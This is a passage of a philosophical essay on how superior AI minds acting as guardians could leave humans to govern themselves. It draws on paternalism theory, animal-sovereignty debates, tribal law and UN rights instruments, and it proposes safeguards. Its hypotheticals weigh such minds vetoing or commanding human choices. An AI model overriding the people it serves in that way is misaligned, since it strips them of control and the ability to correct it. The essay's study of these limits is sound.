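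Den Hartogh thinks that the moving line conceals paternalism, and he would rather openly weigh the harm, the patient's values, his abilities and the wrong of overruling him. Fogal and Schwan also want to drop the yes-or-no test of competence. Their complaints are persuasive in a hospital, where the doctor and the patient's family can check each other's weighing. But a fixed line, even an arbitrary one, would protect people better against a superior mind. The voting age of eighteen is arbitrary, for example, but it means that no official judges whether each voter is wise enough to vote.

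### Seventy per cent and ninety-nine

To see what better judgement might justify, suppose that 100 patients must each choose between an operation that would probably prolong their lives but cause a lot of pain, and a gentler treatment. If they choose alone, 70 of them choose rightly, while a superior mind would choose rightly for 99. "Rightly" has to mean by the patient's own values, since someone who longs to see a grandchild born and someone who dreads pain may need different treatments. If it meant by the superior mind's values, the figure of 99 would show only how often that mind's choices matched its own values.

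Suppose 80 patients would follow the superior mind's advice, and 90 would go along if its choice took effect unless they objected. In each case, the rest decide for themselves and are right 70 per cent of the time.

| Power | What the superior mind does | Who has the last word | Patients treated rightly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Stays out of it | The patient | 70 |
| Advice | Recommends a treatment and explains why | The patient | 93 |
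| Default | Arranges a treatment unless the patient objects | The patient | 96 |
| Veto | Blocks a choice that it thinks wrong | The superior mind, with only two options | 99 |
| Command | Chooses the treatment | The superior mind | 99 |

Because there are only two treatments here, vetoing one has the same effect as ordering the other. If there were ten, the patient could still choose among the other nine.

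Command does very well compared with leaving patients alone, but it should be compared with advice and the default. It helps only about six more patients than advice does and about three more than the default, so the case for force has to rest on those few patients. If distrust of the superior mind were so widespread that only 20 people took its advice, command would help 23 more than advice would, and the case would be much stronger.

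When a patient and the superior mind disagree in this example, and their mistakes are independent, the superior mind is right about 98 per cent of the time. A patient who insists on the other treatment cannot reasonably say that he probably knows better. He can still object that it is his life, because inferring a right to decide from greater knowledge is the expert/boss fallacy.

Cholbi's account of paternalism helps to show how strong that reply is. He thinks paternalism is wrong because the paternalist puts her own judgement in place of someone else's, and that it is worse the more she intrudes. Advice does not intrude, because it gives the patient reasons and leaves him to judge them. A default relies partly on people not bothering to object, which is a small intrusion if objecting is easy. A command replaces the patient's judgement altogether. But Cholbi considers the wrong serious,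 not absolute, so a large enough benefit could outweigh it.

Cholbi also thinks it is generally worse to override someone's goals than his way of pursuing them. The choice between a longer life and a gentler one is about goals. A patient who wants to live but is about to take ten times the right dose because he misread the label is more like the man in Mill's example who is about to cross a bridge without knowing it is unsafe. Mill would let a bystander seize the man, because he does not want to fall into the river, but would let him take the risk once he knows about the danger.

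A superior mind could apply Mill's example of the unsafe bridge to nearly every human decision, since these depend on facts that people don't know. The example lets it stop people and tell them those facts, but it must then let them decide. In many cases it could not explain its reasons in terms people would follow, and would have to point to its track record instead. That would still be advice, and people could act on it as they do when they take a medicine whose chemistry they don't understand.

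Pope goes further in *A New Normative Defense of Hard Paternalism*, arguing that it is right to override a competent person's choice for his own good when seven conditions all hold. The difference in error rates gives this view some support. Over twenty such choices in a lifetime, a person would make about six mistakes, while the superior mind would make one every five lifetimes. Many people already accept seat-belt laws. But voters can repeal those laws, which still leave them free to decide where to drive and whom to marry.

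The stakes matter as well as the odds. A rich guardian could refund the losses of everyone who ignored its advice about savings, so it would have little reason to forbid risky investments, but it cannot compensate a patient for his own death. A patient who finds the odds frightening can also ask the superior mind to choose for him, and with a gap this wide many sensible people would. This would be consent, not paternalism, provided he could take back the power to decide.

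A town's decisions differ from a patient's because they can kill people who did not agree to them. Suppose the council picks the right flood defences 70 per cent of the time, and the superior mind 99 per cent. If the council is wrong, the drowned will include children and people who voted for the better wall. Mill's rule allows force to prevent harm to others, so the superior mind has a reason to step in that does not depend on knowing what is good for the people it overrules. That reason could support a veto over a sea wall so bad that it would kill people, but not over the school timetable.

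## How could a stronger party leave a weaker one to govern itself?

A guardian that may block a town's deadly sea wall but must leave its school timetable alone needs a rule for which decisions it may override. Political theorists have proposed such rules for how humans, as the stronger party, should treat animals. No state has fully adopted any of their designs, but the theorists had to settle practical questions that a promise of respect leaves open, such as who guards the border and who decides when a rescue is warranted.

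### Four designs for animals

The Great Ape Project wanted rights for individual apes. Goodin, Pateman and Pateman (1997), in *Simian Sovereignty*, went further and considered an autonomous territory for great apes under international protection. They observed that people exercise their declared human rights inside self-governing states, and that a people's right to run its own affairs normally gives outsiders a duty to stay out. Apes already live without human government, so nobody would have to judge whether they were ready for independence, as trustees did with colonies. Humans would give up the land but would still have to guard it, because apes could not keep out logging companies.

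The best-known scheme comes from *Zoopolis* (2011), a book by the Canadian theorists Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka, who restate it in *A Defense of Animal Citizens and Sovereigns* (2013) while answering their critics. Every animal would have a right not to be killed or harmed for human benefit, and further rights would depend on how the animal lives in relation to people. Wild animals would be sovereign over their territory. Humans would build no more roads, towns or mines there, stop polluting it and compensate for harm they cause, but could still rescue animals in some disasters. Mice, crows and other wild animals that live in human settlements would be "denizens", who may stay without having all the rights and duties of members.

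Domesticated animals become citizens, because humans bred them for life in human society and leaving a dairy cow to herself would be abandonment. They get a home in that society and public health care, and their interests count towards the public good. They also get a say in the rules. A cow cannot vote, so people who know her well work out what she wants from her behaviour and represent her in politics, much as others do for small children. *Zoopolitan Citizenship* (2014), a paper on whether animals need these political rights, gives a good reason for wanting rights of some kind. A proxy can enforce them, and then "speaks for someone, and not merely for something".

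That is more than the New York courts gave Happy the elephant, but humans would still do all the interpreting. A farmer who loves his cows may sincerely report that they like the life he gives them, whether or not they do. This design would suit adult humans badly because they can state their own wishes, and a superior mind that interpreted those wishes for them would take away some of their power to speak for themselves.

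In *Wild Animal Protectorates*, Hooley (2022) thinks that calling wild animals sovereign stretches the word "beyond recognition". He mainly objects that it hides how much human states must do to stop their own citizens from harming wild animals. He would treat wild animals' lands as protectorates, modelled on protected human states, which he thinks would handle borders, political representation and international protection better. The dispute is partly about words, since Donaldson and Kymlicka count protectorates as a form of sovereignty.

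The human precedents vary widely in how much power the weaker party kept. Tonga kept its own monarchy and laws as a British protected state from 1900 to 1970, while France ruled Morocco as a protectorate and left the sultan little real power.

| Design | What humans would give up | What humans would keep |
|---|---|---|
| Ape territory (Goodin and colleagues) | The land, and any claim to rule it | Guarding it |
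| Sovereignty for wild animals (Donaldson and Kymlicka) | Expansion into wild land, and pollution that reaches it | Drawing the borders, and rescue in some disasters |
| Citizenship for domesticated animals (Donaldson and Kymlicka) | Using animals as they please, and defining the public good for humans alone | Making the laws, and interpreting what the animals want |
| Wild animal protectorates (Hooley) | Their citizens' freedom to harm wild animals | A standing role as protector and representative |

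Only the first two designs leave the weaker party mostly to itself, and even in those the stronger party protects the border. Humans living alongside superior minds would probably need the same protection, because even if one group of superior minds left them alone, another might not.

### Do gazelles have a government?

Sovereignty for wild animals makes sense only if they can mostly look after themselves. Horta (2013), in *Zoopolis, Intervention, and the State of Nature*, disputes that they can. In a stable population, an average of one offspring per parent survives to adulthood. Some fish lay millions of eggs, so nearly all of their young starve or are eaten soon after hatching. Horta concludes that most wild animals live in "irretrievably failed states" and in a permanent humanitarian catastrophe. How much suffering this involves depends on whether newly hatched fish can feel pain, which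 is uncertain, but many young mammals also die before adulthood.

Donaldson and Kymlicka's *Zoopolis* allows large-scale intervention only if it prevents a catastrophe, leaves the animals able to run their own lives afterwards and does not alter food cycles. Horta replies that there is no earlier, happier state to restore, and that food cycles cause many of the deaths. He also notes that Donaldson and Kymlicka see nothing degrading in a dog's dependence on people, so they can hardly object to dependence as such. For now, he recommends research and modest help such as vaccination rather than re-engineering the savannah.

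He also asks who governs, since a political community needs someone to make decisions for it and many wild animals never decide anything together. Some do, and a post on GLOBALCIT, a website about citizenship, describes pods, clans and herds that settle on leaders, build consensus and make up after conflicts. But a herd of gazelles that decides where to graze is deciding only for itself, not for the lions in the same area.

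Cochrane (2013), in *Cosmozoopolis*, doubts that the animals of a savannah have any shared affairs to run, because a cheetah's success often means a gazelle's death. He would give animals rights according to their capacities and interests, wherever they live. Wild animals would have a claim to medicine in their waterhole if it could save them from a slow death cheaply and without side effects. A starving animal may have an interest in its community changing, even if it runs from the people who come to change it. He adds that protecting sovereign communities from one another could require a lot of interference, since chimpanzees wage lethal wars on their neighbours.

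Donaldson and Kymlicka reply that both critics mistake the purpose of sovereignty, which is to protect a way of life tied to a place against conquest, colonisation and alien rule, not to reward groups that cooperate well. Lions and gazelles are enemies, but both lose their home if farmers plough the savannah. Human states also contain rivals and strangers who share little except the land they depend on.

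Their reply about suffering is that humans could stop falcons from eating songbirds only by confining them separately, which would turn nature into a zoo. They add that safety is not the only thing that matters. Murder rates in some Latin American and African countries are almost a hundred times those in some East Asian ones, yet nobody would let Japan take over Honduras to make it safer. Powerful states would abuse such permission, and Hondurans have an interest in working out for themselves how to live, even if they make mistakes.

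This is a good argument for leaving Honduras alone, but a weaker one for leaving rabbits alone. Milburn (2016), in *Nonhuman animals and sovereignty*, compares an island where stoats eat rabbits with an imaginary country called Husbandria, where marauders kill most of the farmers but enough survive to keep the population steady. Although the farmers cope as a group, outsiders would still have a duty to help them. Milburn also distinguishes a state that has failed at something from a failed state. Every human government fails somebody badly, but people can recognize their mistakes and change the law, which stoats cannot do.

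Most of these objections do not apply to humans, who make decisions together, have common affairs and can reform, but Horta's argument from suffering does. About 60 million people die every year, many of them in pain, and a superior mind might see this much as Horta sees the deaths of young fish. Donaldson and Kymlicka respond that a theory of justice has to take mortal creatures as they are. That would be a poor answer to a mind that could cure ageing, but such a mind could offer people the cure and let them accept or refuse it, which nobody can do for a fish.

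Cochrane's alternative carries a different risk for humans. In his scheme, decision-makers weigh an animal's interest in its home against other interests. Donaldson and Kymlicka point out that European settlers' arguments for entering the Americas could also give the inhabitants' interests some weight, and the inhabitants still lost their land. Humans would fare no better if their interests were weighed against a super-beneficiary's, so they would need a right to their territory that held even when someone found a better use for the land.

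### Whose idea of sovereignty?

The proposals for animals borrow heavily from arguments about colonised peoples, some of whom reject the concepts these arguments use. The Mohawk political theorist Taiaiake Alfred argued in 1999 that sovereignty is a European idea of absolute and coercive authority, which fits badly with Indigenous traditions of leadership by persuasion. The Cree writer Billy-Ray Belcourt has objected that *Zoopolis* takes the settler state for granted. The book would make animals citizens of countries such as Canada, whose claim to the land many Indigenous people dispute.

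The idea of separate territories also has problems. *The Rediscovery of Indigenous Thought in the Modern Legal System*, an article on the campaign for great apes' legal personhood, contrasts a modern habit of separating and ranking with an Indigenous habit of looking for connections. A hunter who believes he owes the deer respect and restraint does not fulfil those duties by leaving the forest to them. But the contrast is too simple to fit thousands of different Indigenous peoples. The Haudenosaunee, for example, describe their early agreement with the Dutch as a canoe and a ship travelling down the same river, with neither crew steering the other's vessel. This image expresses a strong principle of non-interference between peoples who share a river and keep meeting.

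Separation can also burden people unfairly. In *An Ape Ethic and the Question of Personhood* (The Montreal Review), Gregory Tague asks humans to leave vast tracts of tropical forest under the great apes' stewardship. Many of the people who live in or near those forests have ancestral claims that their governments barely recognise. They could lose their land to the apes, while the rich countries that buy the timber would lose very little.

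Theorists sympathetic to animals have begun to move away from the single state. *Interspecies Political Scales and the Question of Legitimacy*, a reply to later work by Donaldson and Kymlicka, agrees with them that people should look beyond unitary nation-states with absolute sovereignty. Humans under a stronger party would have reason to look beyond them too, because such a party tends to recognise whatever form of government it finds easiest to deal with, as American officials arguably did when they approved tribes' constitutions. Superior minds might offer self-government to a single world council because negotiating with thousands of towns, churches and nations would be tedious. Many people would then live under a government they had not chosen, which had become powerful because their guardian recognised it.

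### Harm to members

Any of these designs would need rules for stepping in. The case for stepping in depends on who is being harmed, and harm to the community's own members is the hardest to judge from outside.

Julia Martinez, a member of the Santa Clara Pueblo in New Mexico, married a Navajo man in 1941. Under a 1939 rule, the Pueblo accepted as members the children of men who married outsiders but not the children of women who did. Martinez's children grew up in the Pueblo and spoke its language, but they could not vote there, inherit her home or count on staying after she died. She and her daughter Audrey sued under the Indian Civil Rights Act of 1968, in which Congress required tribal governments to give everyone the equal protection of their laws.

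In *Santa Clara Pueblo v. Martinez* (1978), the Supreme Court ruled against them by seven votes to one without deciding whether the rule was fair. It held that the Pueblo was immune from the suit and that federal courts could enforce the Act only through habeas corpus, for people a tribe was detaining. Other complaints had to go to the tribe's own institutions. Justice Thurgood Marshall reasoned that Congress had wanted both to protect individuals and to strengthen tribal self-government, and that federal lawsuits over internal rules would damage self-government. Justice Byron White, dissenting, thought it unrealistic to send people for redress to the leaders who had wronged them.

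White's point is serious, because a right is worth little if only the accused can enforce it. But the trial judge had given the best reason for restraint when he wrote that overturning a tribe's decisions about membership, however good the reasons, would "destroy cultural identity under the guise of saving it". The appeals court had answered that this rule was fairly recent. The members of the Pueblo reportedly voted to drop the distinction in 2012. People can reform their own rules, as Milburn says, but here it took them more than seventy years, and Martinez's children suffered from the delay.

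In considering whether outsiders should use force, Donaldson and Kymlicka ask whether a government is attacking its people or merely failing to protect them, whether it is grossly negligent, whether the victims want help, and whether outsiders could remove the wrong without tearing the whole society apart. They cite a United Nations estimate that 200 million women are missing worldwide, mainly in India and China, because of infanticide, neglect and selective abortion. Nobody proposes to invade either country, because the practices are so embedded in daily life. By the same tests, Martinez had a much better case for outside help than a gazelle has. The Pueblo had made the rule deliberately, and she was asking for help. A court could have struck out that one rule and left the rest alone, which would have been far milder than an invasion.

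The Court's restraint was a choice by the stronger party. Congress could have used its plenary power over tribes to give Martinez a federal remedy right after the ruling, and it still could.

The most useful part of the decision is the exception for people in detention. An outside court can ask a tribe to justify detaining someone, while the tribe keeps control of its marriage rules, schools and land. A guardian of humans could have a similar power to free people whom a community held unjustly, along with a duty to take in anyone who wanted to leave. It could also criticise and advise the community freely. It could use force to stop mass killing or slavery, but not to change an unfair inheritance rule or reduce a high murder rate.

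This leaves some victims without a remedy, and it works only if they have somewhere decent to go. Martinez's children could live elsewhere in the United States. People who left a human town might find that superior minds ran every alternative, which would make leaving a much harder choice.

The rule works poorly for children, because they cannot leave on their own and never agreed to the community's terms. Horta notes that people would pull children out of water full of crocodiles no matter how much the children were enjoying the swim. Human courts already order blood transfusions for children when their parents refuse consent. If a town denied its children a safe cure for a fatal disease, a superior mind would have a strong case for treating them. It would have no similar case for choosing their religion, or for raising them itself because it would be a better parent.

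### Harm to outsiders

A community's authority over its own affairs does not cover what it does to others. Donaldson and Kymlicka cite the American political philosopher John Rawls, who held that no society may recklessly use up its own resources and then claim its neighbour's. They accept that outsiders may intervene to stop a society from doing so, and add that human societies constantly do the same to wild animals.

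Humans might also mistreat digital minds. Suppose a self-governing town ran a thousand digital minds as unpaid servants and erased their memories whenever they complained. If those minds had moral status, the town could not justify this by appealing to self-government, any more than a slave-owning state could. Luck's case for a guardian that may intervene is strongest here. The superior minds could inspect the town's computers, free the servants and demand compensation, but they would have no reason to take over unrelated services such as the hospital.

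It is less clear whether digital minds who live in the town are outsiders. If they were full members with votes, they could copy themselves until they controlled the council. If the humans denied them membership, they would be like Martinez's children, subject to rules that others made. The best compromise might be to make them denizens, with residence and legal protection but no equal vote. This is uncomfortable because governments have used similar terms to keep foreign workers without political rights for decades. It would be easier to defend if the digital minds could leave at any time and had full citizenship somewhere else.

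A stronger party can also go too far in protecting outsiders. Two months before *Martinez*, in *Oliphant v. Suquamish Indian Tribe* (1978), the Supreme Court held that tribes could not try non-Native people for crimes. The justices worried about outsiders facing unfamiliar courts. But federal prosecutors declined many cases against non-Native people, so some non-Native men could beat women on reservations with little fear of a trial. Congress restored part of the tribes' power in 2013.

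Superior minds could stretch the idea of harm much further. A super-beneficiary might say that people harmed it by farming a valley that it could use better. Any land that humans held would then give outsiders a reason to intervene. To prevent this, harm has to mean something like injury, theft or pollution, and cannot include missing out on benefits that someone else would have gained from humans' share.

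### The risk of collapse

The conditions in *Zoopolis* work better for a disaster than for ordinary suffering. If a plague or a meteor threatened to wipe out a human community, superior minds could deal with the threat and leave the community able to govern itself again. They could ask first if the community still had a working government. Otherwise, they would have to act without asking and hand power back by a fixed date.

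Someone also has to decide what counts as a collapse. The emergency might never end by a superior mind's own standards, so it would be better to compare a community with its own recent past. If deaths rose tenfold in a year, most people would agree that something had gone badly wrong, and they could check the increase themselves. Husbandria's marauders kill at a steady rate, so it would not count as a collapse under this test, but outsiders could still act there because its members were being slaughtered.

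### Humans who serve ants

Tight limits on a guardian can also do harm. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Conitzer imagines that ants could somehow make humans serve their interests. He wants to know how people could usefully direct an AI as far beyond them as they are beyond ants. He tells the story through invented memoirs by the humans, who work under different rules in each.

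In one memoir, humans build bridges for the ants and spear anteaters, which is what ants would ask for if they could. They study nothing else, so when disease kills the colonies they don't know what to do. In another, humans may study freely and tell the ants what they learn, but may not act on it. They can report where food and predators are, but they cannot explain a fungus to an ant. Elsewhere, humans may act, but only in ways that ants would recognise. They steer infected ants away from the colony, which is not enough, and they may not use an antifungal drug because no ant could understand it.

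Humans could try to do whatever they think the ants would want. In the last memoir, a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences studies the ants and decides that they would like to travel at close to the speed of light. Engineers then build the ships, although members of the Council disagreed about it. Conitzer doubts that there is any fact about what ants would want in such matters, since an ant that could understand the offer would no longer be much like an ant. The Council is acting on its own ideas, and people who interpret a cow's wishes risk doing the same on a smaller scale, although a cow's views about grass are easier to discover than an ant's views about space travel.

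Conitzer argues neither for nor against the freedom of AI, and his ants do not govern themselves in any interesting sense. But his story shows a problem with protecting humans by letting superior minds do only what humans can understand. Under that rule, a town could die of a disease that its neighbours knew how to cure. Letting superior minds only give advice would do less harm to humans than to ants, because people can act on advice whose reasons they cannot follow. That rule still fails if only a superior mind could make or administer the cure.

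Unlike the ants, humans can authorise a result. A town could ask the superior minds to stop an epidemic by a set date and forbid them to change anything else, even if nobody in the town understood the treatment. Conitzer thinks some matters may be permanently beyond human understanding, but the town could make such a request without understanding them. It would still need to find out whether the treatment had changed anything else, and might have to rely on the superior minds to tell it.

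## What would a floor have to add so that humans are not wards?

A town that authorises a cure, and then has to ask the healer what else has changed, governs itself only up to a point. It can refuse the treatment but cannot find out exactly what it accepted. Reservations and trusteeships had gaps like this too, and guardians' promises usually failed at the gaps. Those failures suggest seven additions to a floor that otherwise guarantees only resources, health and safety:

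- legal capacity that no comparison of ability can remove;
- a defined range of matters that humans decide;
- resources that humans own and do not receive as rations;
- consent before the terms change;
- a way to contest decisions before a body that the guardian does not control;
- information that humans can understand;
- a way out of the arrangement.

Versions of most of these additions already exist on paper. States adopted a treaty on disabled people's rights in 2006 and a declaration on Indigenous peoples' rights in 2007, and people who had lived under guardians helped draft both.

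### Legal capacity

Many guardianships began with a finding that the ward was not able enough. American officials judged which Native landowners were competent, and the League of Nations ranked whole peoples by whether they could govern themselves. A superior mind that found humans less able than itself would be correct, unlike those officials and the League.

The floor would have to guarantee legal capacity to every adult human. Legal capacity is the power to make decisions that the law treats as binding, such as signing a lease, refusing an operation or suing someone. Nobody could remove it by proving that someone else would decide better.

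Article 12 of the United Nations' *Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities* comes close to this. It gives disabled people the same legal capacity as everybody else in all aspects of life, and it obliges states to provide the support they may need to use it. The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which monitors the treaty, interprets the article in *General comment No. 1 (2014)*. The committee distinguishes legal capacity from mental capacity, which is skill at making decisions and varies with a person's surroundings. On its reading, poor decision-making skill is never a reason to take legal capacity away, because people have that capacity simply by being human.

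Officials have usually removed people's legal capacity because of a diagnosis, a decision with bad consequences, or a failed test of decision-making skill like the one hospitals use. The Committee rejects all three grounds. It objects to the test because officials apply it to disabled people in particular, and because it relies on officials accurately judging what goes on in someone's mind. A superior mind could avoid both objections, since it could test all humans alike and might be very good at reading them. The Committee's broader claim, that being human is enough for legal capacity, would still protect people.

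A rule that being human is enough for legal capacity doesn't exclude digital minds, so it need not be the favouritism that worries Shulman and Bostrom. Digital minds could qualify on other grounds without weakening anyone else's capacity, although giving every copy a vote would bring back the problem of humans being outnumbered.

The Committee wants states to stop deciding for disabled people and to support their decisions instead. Suppose a man with an intellectual disability wants to leave a group home for a flat. A guardian would ask whether the flat was good for him and could refuse to sign. A supporter, perhaps a friend he has chosen, would go through the rent with him, practise the bus route and help him explain to the landlord what he wants. If he takes the flat against his friend's advice, the lease is still valid. He can dismiss the friend at any time, and others can challenge a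 friend who ignores his wishes. A supporter may give a great deal of help, possibly more than most guardians do, and a superior mind could be an excellent supporter.

The stronger party mainly loses the ability to settle a disagreement by showing that it judges better. It has to persuade people, and sometimes it will fail and have to let them make a mistake. It also has to pay for the support, which the Committee thinks states must provide at little or no charge and may not refuse as too burdensome.

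The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities has provided a fairly precise test of whether a floor meets this condition. In 2014 it described deciding in someone's place by three features: the person loses legal capacity, even if only for one decision; someone else can appoint the decision-maker against her will; and the decision-maker goes by her supposed best interests. In 2018 the Committee corrected "and" to "or", so any one feature is now enough. Without the correction, a guardian might have escaped the description by letting its wards choose it. An inspector of a human floor could look for any adult to whom one of these features applies.

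Few governments accept all of this. When Canada joined the Convention in 2010, it reserved the right to keep substitute decision-makers in appropriate circumstances, with safeguards. Australia had declared in 2008 that it understood the treaty to allow substitute decisions and compulsory treatment as a last resort. Peru and Colombia are exceptions, having since abolished guardianship for nearly all disabled adults. The Committee's findings on Article 12, collected by the International Disability Alliance (2025), include a complaint that Finland still had many disabled people under guardianship after a reform. The Committee's strictness may discourage reform, because it still considers a state in breach of the treaty if that state introduces supported decision-making but keeps some guardianship.

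Psychiatrists have a more serious objection. The World Psychiatric Association asked the Committee to reconsider, arguing that treatment without consent can protect people with severe mental disorders if it is carefully overseen. It thinks the law should authorise compulsory hospital stays only for limited periods, after which the patient gets a new hearing. A woman in a psychotic episode might stop eating because she believes her food is poisoned, and respecting her refusal of treatment could kill her.

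A floor could let doctors treat a patient without making every human a ward. The doctors would compare her with herself a month earlier, not with someone cleverer, and their power would end when she recovered. A superior mind that wanted to treat all humans as patients would have to show that they had all lost abilities.

When someone cannot express any wishes, as in a coma, the Committee wants others to make serious efforts to find out the person's will and preferences, then follow the "best interpretation" of them. Skowron, in *Giving substance to ‘the best interpretation of will and preferences’*, notes that the Committee has given little guidance on what this standard contains. That could matter a great deal with superior minds, which might claim to interpret everybody's real wishes better than people can, as Conitzer's council did for the ants. A floor should therefore allow interpretation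 only where an adult cannot express her wishes.

### Matters that humans decide

People could each keep their legal capacity and still live in a community with no control over its own laws. Congress gave federal courts the power to try murders within tribes, and officials banned the sun dance. To prevent this, a floor needs to list the matters on which human communities have the final say.

The Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples (United Nations, 2007) sets a floor that includes self-government. Article 4 recognises a right to self-government in "internal and local affairs" and to ways of paying for it. Other articles cover schools, courts, membership, land, and health and housing programmes. The Declaration calls these rights minimum standards for the "survival, dignity and well-being" of Indigenous peoples, so it treats self-government as a necessity.

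"Internal and local" would be a weak boundary against superior minds, because almost anything a human town did would affect somebody outside it, and those minds could trace the effects further than anyone else. A better rule would name in advance the matters left to the community, including land use, schools, medicine, family life, membership and its own constitution. It would also make the guardian prove that an exception applied, as American officials must now do if they refuse a tribe's request to run its own clinic. The exceptions could be narrow, such as mass killing, slavery or injury to outsiders.

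This would require the stronger party to accept worse schools than it could provide, and different rules in neighbouring towns. One can test whether the list is genuine by finding a decision that the guardian strongly opposed and checking whether it took effect. Small defeats are weak evidence, since a guardian could stage them.

A list of rights does not prevent every quarrel inside a community. Article 33 of the Declaration gives a people the right to determine its own membership, and Article 44 guarantees all the Declaration's rights equally to men and women. Both sides in the dispute over Julia Martinez's children could therefore have cited the Declaration.

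### Property instead of rations

The power to decide means little to people who can lose their food if their provider dislikes the decision. Congress got the Black Hills by threatening to end the Sioux's rations. Under this addition to the floor, humans or their communities hold their share as property, and the income reaches them whatever they do with it. Article 26 of the United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples recognises their right to own, use, develop and control land, as well as to live on it.

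Copying Article 26 word for word would not give humans enough, because it covers only what peoples already hold or used to hold. Bostrom and Shulman expect the overwhelming majority of future resources, even within the Solar System, to lie in outer space, and they warn that existing territorial and property arrangements offer no stable framework for them. Humans could own the whole Earth and still hold a shrinking fraction of all resources. A 0.01% share for humans therefore has to include a share of growth.

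Owners can also lose their property. Many Native landowners lost their plots soon after the trust ended, and superior minds would be much better traders than anyone those landowners met. A ban on selling would help, but if the guardian imposed it, the property would be back in trust. Humans could instead impose the ban on themselves, for example by holding most of the share in common under a rule that only a large majority could change.

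The stronger party gives up resources it might use better, along with its easiest way of putting pressure on people. People can check this by seeing whether the income continues after they do something the stronger party dislikes.

### Consent before the terms change

The Kiowa had a consent clause in their treaty, and Congress broke it. The standard in the Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples is "free, prior and informed consent", meaning that people agree without coercion, before the decision, and knowing what it involves. Its strength varies by article. States may not relocate a people, or store hazardous materials on its land, without its consent. For new laws, mines and dams, they must consult in good faith "in order to obtain" consent, but the text leaves open what happens if people refuse. A relevant public interest is enough to justify military activity on Indigenous land,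 and the United States would surely have claimed this exception for its nuclear tests in the Marshall Islands.

Some governments thought even this went too far. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Declaration on Rights of Indigenous Peoples* records a vote of 143 to 4, with 11 abstentions, after nearly 25 years of negotiation. Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States voted against. The Australian delegate objected that part of the population could veto the legitimate decisions of a democratic government, and Canada also objected to consent as a veto. All four later endorsed the text, which is not legally binding. Mondaq's *The UNDRIP Trajectory In Canada* reports that Canada called the declaration "aspirational" when it changed its position in 2010.

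Australia's argument has some force among equals. A country of 21 million may reasonably build a railway that a few thousand people oppose, if those people can vote and have a fair chance of persuading others. Humans would have much less chance of winning a vote among superior minds that outnumbered them, so the majority's legitimacy would do little to reassure them.

A reasonable floor would require human consent for changing its terms, moving people or treating their bodies. On other matters, a duty to consult might be enough. A veto over every measure that affected humans would be too much, because it would let a small group obstruct nearly everything that superior minds did.

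Recent events in British Columbia show why consent has to cover the guarantee itself. In 2019 its legislature unanimously passed an Act requiring the province to bring its laws into line with the Declaration. Mondaq's *B.C. Court Of Appeal Finds Mineral Tenure Regime Inconsistent With UNDRIP* reports that a minister assured legislators the Act would not give the Declaration direct legal force. In December 2025 the province's Court of Appeal ruled two to one that it had. The case concerned an online system that let miners claim public land without anyone consulting the First Nations affected (Lanthier 2026, *UNDRIP Becomes Enforceable Law In BC*).

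The government's support for the Act then weakened. *Eby called changes to Indigenous law 'non-negotiable,' but series of backdowns ensued* (Narcity, 2026) reports that the premier first proposed to amend the Act and then to suspend its main parts for three years. First Nations leaders accused him of betrayal. In April 2026 his government, which had a one-seat majority, dropped the proposed suspension for that session. *First Nations leader says he's open to talks with Doerkson* (Depner, 2026) reports that by November a new Conservative government had promised to repeal the Act. Because the Act is an ordinary statute, First Nations can protest its repeal but cannot veto it.

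If human consent were required in the same way for changes to a floor, the stronger party would have to bargain for any change, even if it came to think the terms wasteful. We could tell whether the consent was real by what happened after humans refused. If humans had agreed to every proposal for a century, that would be a bad sign, because superior minds may simply be very persuasive. Bostrom and Shulman suggest protective interfaces and stricter standards for informed consent to guard against such persuasion. They also think consent is an unreliable safeguard for digital minds as clever as human adults, partly because someone might engineer them to agree. Humans would have much the same weakness if someone understood them well enough.

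### Complaints and information

The people of South West Africa could not sue over their treatment, and the judges rejected the claims of the two states that sued over it. A floor would prevent this by letting any affected person or community bring a case in their own name, before a body whose orders bind the guardian and whose members, budget and rules the guardian cannot change. Article 40 of the Declaration calls for much of this, including prompt decisions and effective remedies for violations of individual and collective rights.

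It is hard to say who should sit on this body. A superior mind's lawyers might outargue human judges, and humans could not easily tell whether a panel of superior minds was independent. Perhaps the work could be divided. Human judges can decide whether a vote took place, whether the money arrived and whether the guardian kept within the list of human matters. On questions such as the safety of a drug, they could ask several systems from different makers and investigate where the answers differed.

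With this addition, the stronger party would lose some cases that it deserves to win, as well as those it deserves to lose. The evidence that it works would be a case in which the guardian cared about the outcome, lost, and obeyed the ruling.

A court can do little for people who don't know what the guardian is doing. The American government could not tell Elouise Cobell and the other account holders what it had collected for them. Humans would need regular accounts of what the guardian holds for them, notice of what it plans, and a plain description of how those plans would probably change their lives and how certain those effects are. They wouldn't need to understand, for example, how a treatment works.

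The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities expects institutions such as banks to explain themselves in a format their customers can understand. Superior minds would have to do the same for humans, even if that meant giving up some efficient arrangements whose consequences nobody could explain plainly. They would also have to disclose information they would rather withhold.

People could test the explanations by writing down what a measure should change for them, then comparing this with what has happened a year later. If they were often surprised, the information was inadequate, however clear it had seemed. This test would miss effects that nobody noticed. Bostrom and Shulman suggest personal AI assistants that help people evaluate other AIs' arguments, but warn that humans would find it hard to verify that even a trustworthy AI was trustworthy. A community would be safer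 with several assistants that it could replace.

### A way out

A floor would have to give both individuals and communities a way out of guardianship that works in practice. Palau was free on paper to leave American trusteeship, but its aid depended on accepting American terms. Under a floor, a person could leave her town and still receive her part of the human share, and a community could end its guardian's services and keep its property. The floor would also have to state that the guardian's debts remain after its wards leave, because the American policy of termination ended the government's obligations to tribes along with their wardship.

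Under the Committee's reading of the disability convention, a person can refuse support or end it at any time, but Article 46 of the Declaration rules out any reading that would authorise breaking up an existing state. Governments probably would not have voted for the Declaration without this limit, and an international order in which any group could secede at will might be violent. But because of the limit, a floor for humans should take its rule on leaving from the disability convention. Secession from superior minds would also be easier to accommodate than secession from Canada, provided that humans took only the share already theirs.

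The stronger party loses influence over those who leave, and may still have to protect them from other superior minds. Whether the way out is genuine depends on what people lose by leaving. If nobody leaves, they may be content or they may have nowhere else to live.

### Two charters: an illustration

In an invented example, two human populations each have a charter that gives them 0.01% of all wealth. Total wealth has grown a billionfold, so each share is worth 100,000 times as much as everything people own today. One is a welfare charter, under which superior minds manage the share for the humans' benefit and can change the terms when they judge this best overall. The other is a self-government charter, which has the seven additions.

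Each population includes a town of 20,000 people, 4,000 of them children. Three things happen in each place:

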